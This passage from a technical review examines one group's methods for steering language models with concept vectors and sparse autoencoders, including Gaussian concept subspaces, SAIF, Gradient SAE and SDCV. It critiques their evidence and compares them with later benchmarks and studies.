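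Finally, they compared the vectors of related concepts and found that those in the same category were more alike, most of all the sports events. The sports result may instead come from the mood of the training texts. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "positive samples" and "negative samples", and it seems to have treated "negative" as meaning bad news. In all four pairs of sports texts printed in the appendix, the positive text is upbeat and the negative one is about something going wrong, such as a marathon running out of water. A probe could separate these by mood alone, and four probes that detect mood would produce similar vectors. For places such as towns and islands, the prompts told GPT-4o to include the concept's name in the positive texts, so a probe could separate the texts just by detecting the name.

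### Steering angry reviews towards joy

For the practical test, Zhao and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-2-7B to write angry film reviews of up to ten words and used a "joyful" vector to counter the instruction. At every layer except the first and last, they replaced the last token's representation *h* with (1 − *a*)*h* + *av*, where *v* is the concept vector, rescaled to match *h*, and *a* is the strength. They tried nine strengths from 0.038 to 0.080. GPT-4o rated each review from 0 to 10 for joy and for "coherence", where a lower score meant less repetitive or chaotic text.

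The baselines were a difference-in-means vector and a single probe trained on all the data. For GCS, Zhao and colleagues steered with the average of the sampled vectors.

| Method | Best joy score | Disorder at that strength | Mean joy, all strengths | Mean disorder, all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCS, within one standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| One probe on all the data | 3.02 | 5.92 | 2.01 | 5.22 |
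| Difference-in-means | 1.80 | 5.44 | 1.33 | 5.07 |

GCS clearly beat difference-in-means, whose sample review repeated "Good" hundreds of times, but it did not beat the single probe on joy. Zhao and colleagues argued that GCS is more robust and keeps the text more fluent, and at the best settings its disorder score was about a point lower. No method scored much above 3 out of 10 for joy, and stronger steering usually made the text messier.

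The fluency advantage may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also ran GCS with vectors drawn from within two, three, four and five standard deviations. All the distributions are centred on the same mean, so averaging 1,000 draws from any of them should give almost the same vector. Yet the best joy scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.98, and the disorder scores at those settings from 4.8 to 6.8. If nearly identical vectors can produce scores that far apart, a one-point gap between GCS and the single probe is weak evidence of a real difference. The experiment also didn't test robustness directly, which would have required retraining the single probe on different samples and steering with each version.

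In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on text from GPT-4o because real data was too noisy, that category structure is only one part of plausibility, and that GPT-4o's ratings might be inaccurate.

### Sampling noise and later methods

The case for GCS depends on why the vectors vary. Zhao and colleagues suggested that a concept may have many facets, which a single vector can't capture. Later work makes ordinary sampling error the more likely explanation. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied probes that separate a fixed set of concept examples from random ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the vectors approach a Gaussian distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. This supports the Gaussian assumption in GCS, but it also suggests that the width of the distribution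 mainly reflects how much data each probe was trained on.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found the same trend for difference-in-means vectors. Two vectors computed from separate sets of eight stories per side had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. When they split their full set of 1,000 stories per side in half, the vectors from the two halves had a similarity of at least 0.994. With that much data, there is hardly any spread left to model, and computing one vector from all the stories is simpler.

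Some variation remains even with more data. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a concept's direction changes when researchers contrast it with a different opposite. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors learned for the same concept from different datasets had low similarity. GCS can't capture either kind of variation, because it draws every sample from one pool of texts with one kind of contrast.

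Other methods from 2026 look for extra dimensions in the hidden representations instead of in the probes' weights. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, computed a matrix that preserves the directions in which a concept's examples are strongest and shrinks the others. Steering with this matrix produced degenerate text 13% of the time, compared with 58% for methods that add a single vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also finds several dimensions for a concept, then reduces them to one steering direction, much as GCS did by averaging. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, kept the direction fixed and modelled the steering strength as a bell curve.

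GCS has had little influence on this work so far. Scherbakov and colleagues cite it for the point that a single vector may describe a concept only coarsely, but they don't compare it with their own method. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, cites it as an example of research on linear directions, the view GCS was meant to improve on. Neither Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues mention it in their reviews of related work. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five estimators of concept subspaces, but GCS is not among them.

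## Steering language models with sparse autoencoders

The Gaussian method used a model's hidden representations unedited and averaged over many probes. In 2025 Zhao turned to sparse autoencoders, which let researchers edit the representations before computing a concept vector. The three papers Zhao co-wrote on this in the first half of that year all address how to choose which of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of latents to use.

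### From latent to steering vector

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns the hidden representation *h* into a list of latents *z*, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of *h*, written *ĥ*:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The two *W* matrices and the two lists *b* hold numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

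|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active latents, so most latents are zero. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference *h* − *ĥ* is called the reconstruction error.

Each latent *j* has its own column *dⱼ* in the decoder matrix, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of those columns. The column is therefore a ready-made steering vector. To strengthen whatever latent *j* stands for, one adds a multiple of its column to the representation while the model runs:

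h′ = h + α dⱼ

Difference-in-means computes a direction from labelled examples. A trained sparse autoencoder already provides directions, but researchers still need some evidence, often from labelled examples, to pick the right one.

### SAIF: latents for instructions

In the February 2025 paper on SAIF, He, Zhao and colleagues looked for latents behind a model's ability to follow instructions. For an instruction such as "Translate this sentence into French", the useful latents are active when the instruction is present, however it is worded, and inactive when it is absent. They then steered the model by adding several of these latents' decoder columns at once, each at its own strength, to make it behave as if it had received the instruction.

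He, Zhao and colleagues found that a distinct set of latents encodes a language model's ability to follow instructions. These latents were close in meaning to the instructions, and adding them changed what the model wrote. Success depended on identifying the latents precisely, on using the model's final layer, and on where the instruction appeared in the prompt. The approach also worked with models and autoencoders of different sizes.

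The importance of the final layer makes the result harder to interpret. A vector added that late could produce French text just by making French words more likely. The French output would then be weak evidence of how the model processes a request to translate.

### Latents that affect the output

A latent can be strongly active without affecting the model's answer. For example, a latent might activate strongly when a question is written in capital letters. If later layers don't use that latent to compute the answer, increasing its activation won't steer the model.

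*Beyond Input Activations*, a May 2025 paper by Dong Shu, Xuansheng Wu, Zhao, Du and Liu, presents the hypotheses that active latents contribute unequally to the output and that only the influential ones are useful for steering. The publication index rankdblp, which is built on dblp, lists the paper at the main EMNLP 2025 conference.

The method, Gradient Sparse Autoencoder, adds information from the output side. Multiplying a latent's activation by its gradient, the output's sensitivity to that latent, gives a rough estimate of what the latent contributes:

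contribution of latent j ≈ zⱼ × (∂output / ∂zⱼ)

Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5. The first contributes about 0.1 and the second about 1, so the second ranks higher by contribution even though the first has the higher activation. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and steering often makes large ones.

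Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguished "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from "output features", which have a recognisable effect on what it writes. Few features scored highly as both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, matching methods trained on labelled data.

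### Denoising concept vectors

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao led, came out the same month and uses the autoencoder differently. Its method, SDCV (sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vectors), keeps the two standard ways of getting a concept vector, linear probes and difference-in-means, but is meant to give them cleaner data. Zhao and colleagues assumed that training examples vary in many ways unrelated to the concept, and that some of this variation leaks into the vector.

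It begins by running examples with and without the concept through the model and the autoencoder. Each latent gets a score for how well it separates the two groups. A standard score of this kind is

score = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the latent's average activations with and without the concept, and σ₊² and σ₋² are its variances within each group. (The preprint's formula prints the same variance twice, which is probably a typo.) A latent scores well if its averages are far apart and its values within each group are close together.

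The next step multiplies the *k* best latents by a factor *c* greater than 1, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error, so that nothing the autoencoder missed is lost. If the other latents keep their values, the edit simplifies to

h̃ = h + (c − 1) Σ zⱼ dⱼ

with the sum taken over the top *k* latents only. Zhao and colleagues then compute the concept vector from the edited representations and add it to the model's ordinary ones. The autoencoder is needed only to prepare the vector, so it adds no cost when the model runs.

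For difference-in-means, the new vector is the old one plus (*c* − 1) times a weighted sum of the chosen decoder columns, where each column's weight is the gap μ₊ − μ₋ for its latent.

In an invented example, two latents have columns at right angles. Latent A tracks the concept. Its average differs by 1 between the two groups and its variance is 0.25 in each, so it scores 1 / 0.5 = 2. Latent B tracks something irrelevant, such as text length. Its average also differs by 1, by chance, but its variance is 4 in each group, so it scores 1 / 8 = 0.125. The ordinary vector weights A and B equally, so its similarity to A's direction is 0.71. If *c* is 5 and only A is scaled up, the similarity rises to 0.98.

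This helps with random noise, but Scherbakov and colleagues found that more data does too. The method does not protect against a consistent bias in the examples. If the examples were like Zhao's earlier texts about sports, a latent for mood would probably score highly and be scaled up.

The score also relies only on activations, which *Beyond Input Activations* had just argued are a poor guide to steering. Zhao, Wu, Liu and Du worked on both papers. A natural next step would be to choose latents that both separate the examples and influence the output.

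### How large is the gain?

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 50 test prompts for each concept. The paper appeared in the Findings of EACL, a European language-processing conference, in March 2026. In that version's abstract, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that denoising consistently improves steering success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points on six challenging concepts, while the text stays on topic.

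One of the concepts is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. With a linear probe, denoising raised the success rate from 6% to 20%, or from 3 outputs in 50 to 10. The rate counts only outputs that show the concept beyond those the unsteered model already produces, so steering still had no net effect on four prompts in five after denoising.

With difference-in-means, the preprint reports a gain of only 2 points on the same concept, or one more output in 50. Unless the result changed before publication, the claim that gains are "consistently" at least 4 points is an overstatement.

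The smallest gain, 4 points, is also only two prompts out of 50 and could easily be luck. If two methods each had a true success rate of 13%, the difference between their scores on 50 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 14-point gain for corrigibility with a probe is about twice that, which is suggestive. Using the same prompts for both methods may reduce the noise somewhat. Several concepts improving together would be better evidence than any one of them.

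Zhao and colleagues tried a range of settings and mention no separate set of prompts for choosing among them. Picking the best result on the test prompts inflates the score. For example, if five settings each have a true success rate of 10% and are tested independently on 50 prompts, the best of the five will score about 15% on average. The baselines can benefit from this too, but SDCV could benefit more because it has at least two extra settings, the number of latents and the scaling factor. Testing on new prompts with the settings fixed beforehand would show how much of the gain is real.

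### The case against steering with latents

AxBench, the best-known challenge to this line of work, came out before the denoising paper. This 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford (not Zhao's co-author Xuansheng Wu) compared ways of getting a model to express a given concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive. They also did worse than difference-in-means at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

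AxBench tested steering with individual latents, so its results apply more directly to SAIF than to SDCV, which builds on the simple methods that did better in AxBench. But SDCV's main claim is that it improves on ordinary concept vectors. Anyone who can edit the prompt also needs to know whether the denoised vector works better than prompting.

A broader comparison from October 2026 suggests that this standard is hard to meet. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, including difference-in-means, linear probes and two ways of steering with a single latent, but not SDCV. They used 500 concepts for most measures. Besides the intended effect, they checked for damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. AxBench had checked only fluency and whether the answer followed the instruction.

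Every method that edited hidden representations and produced a stronger expression of the concept than a good prompt also did more damage overall. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects. When the prompts were in other languages, steering often still had the intended effect, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. Yang and colleagues still consider steering useful because its strength is adjustable and it can produce stronger effects than prompting. Methods that train the intervention directly tended to offer a better trade-off than methods that don't, such as difference-in-means and single latents.

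These findings make "maintaining topic relevance" a fairly weak assurance, because a steered model can stay on topic and still get worse at arithmetic or become more likely to answer harmful requests.

### What do the selected latents represent?

Another criticism concerns how researchers choose latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that other researchers had treated as signs of reasoning. They selected candidates much as SDCV does, by dividing the difference in average activation between two kinds of text by the spread, and took the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

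Then they took a few of the words that activated each latent most strongly, such as "wait" or "therefore", and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active, depending on the combination. For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and reworded real reasoning so that it no longer did, and no latent passed every test.

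Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this. In their simplified model, a passage of reasoning has one component that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and another that varies with the wording and the steps. Sparse coding subtracts a fixed amount from every latent and sets any latent smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the constant component has size 1 and the varied component is spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each, so its total length is also 1. If the fixed amount is 0.15, the autoencoder keeps 0.85 of the constant component and none of the varied one, which holds the reasoning. Real autoencoders are more complicated, so Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their tests.

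The same could happen with corrigibility. A latent that separates corrigible answers from others might respond to phrases like "I would accept", and scaling it up would make the model use those phrases more. But the experiments covered only reasoning, and their standard is strict. For a concept with a distinctive vocabulary, such as a sport, a latent that responds to the words may be what one wants.

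Choosing latents by their effect on the output seems to work better. Ma and colleagues saw minimal changes on benchmarks in a small steering study, but *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports much stronger results. Its method first keeps only latents that raise the odds of words associated with a particular reasoning strategy, which eliminates over 99%, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. The method beat existing ones by more than 15% at controlling the strategy. Redirecting models from mistaken lines of reasoning also raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which a change in vocabulary alone would be unlikely to do.

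Choosing latents because people can interpret them is less promising. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and found only a weak relationship between interpretability and usefulness for steering (a rank correlation of about 0.3). Sparse autoencoders may be more promising for removing a concept than for adding one. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that partly suppressing latents controlled a concept more precisely than working with the model's own neurons.

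Overall, the evidence favours the approach of *Beyond Input Activations* over the scoring step in the denoising paper. It doesn't rule out SDCV, which none of these later studies tested.

### Two newer preprints

Zhao's page lists two more preprints above the denoising paper. One has Zhao as first author, with He, Yang, Payani and Du, and the other has He as first author, with Zhao, Payani and Du. Neither that page nor rankdblp gives their titles, so it isn't clear whether they continue the work on sparse autoencoders. rankdblp dates both to 2025, and dblp did not yet list them in late July 2025, so they probably appeared in the second half of the year.
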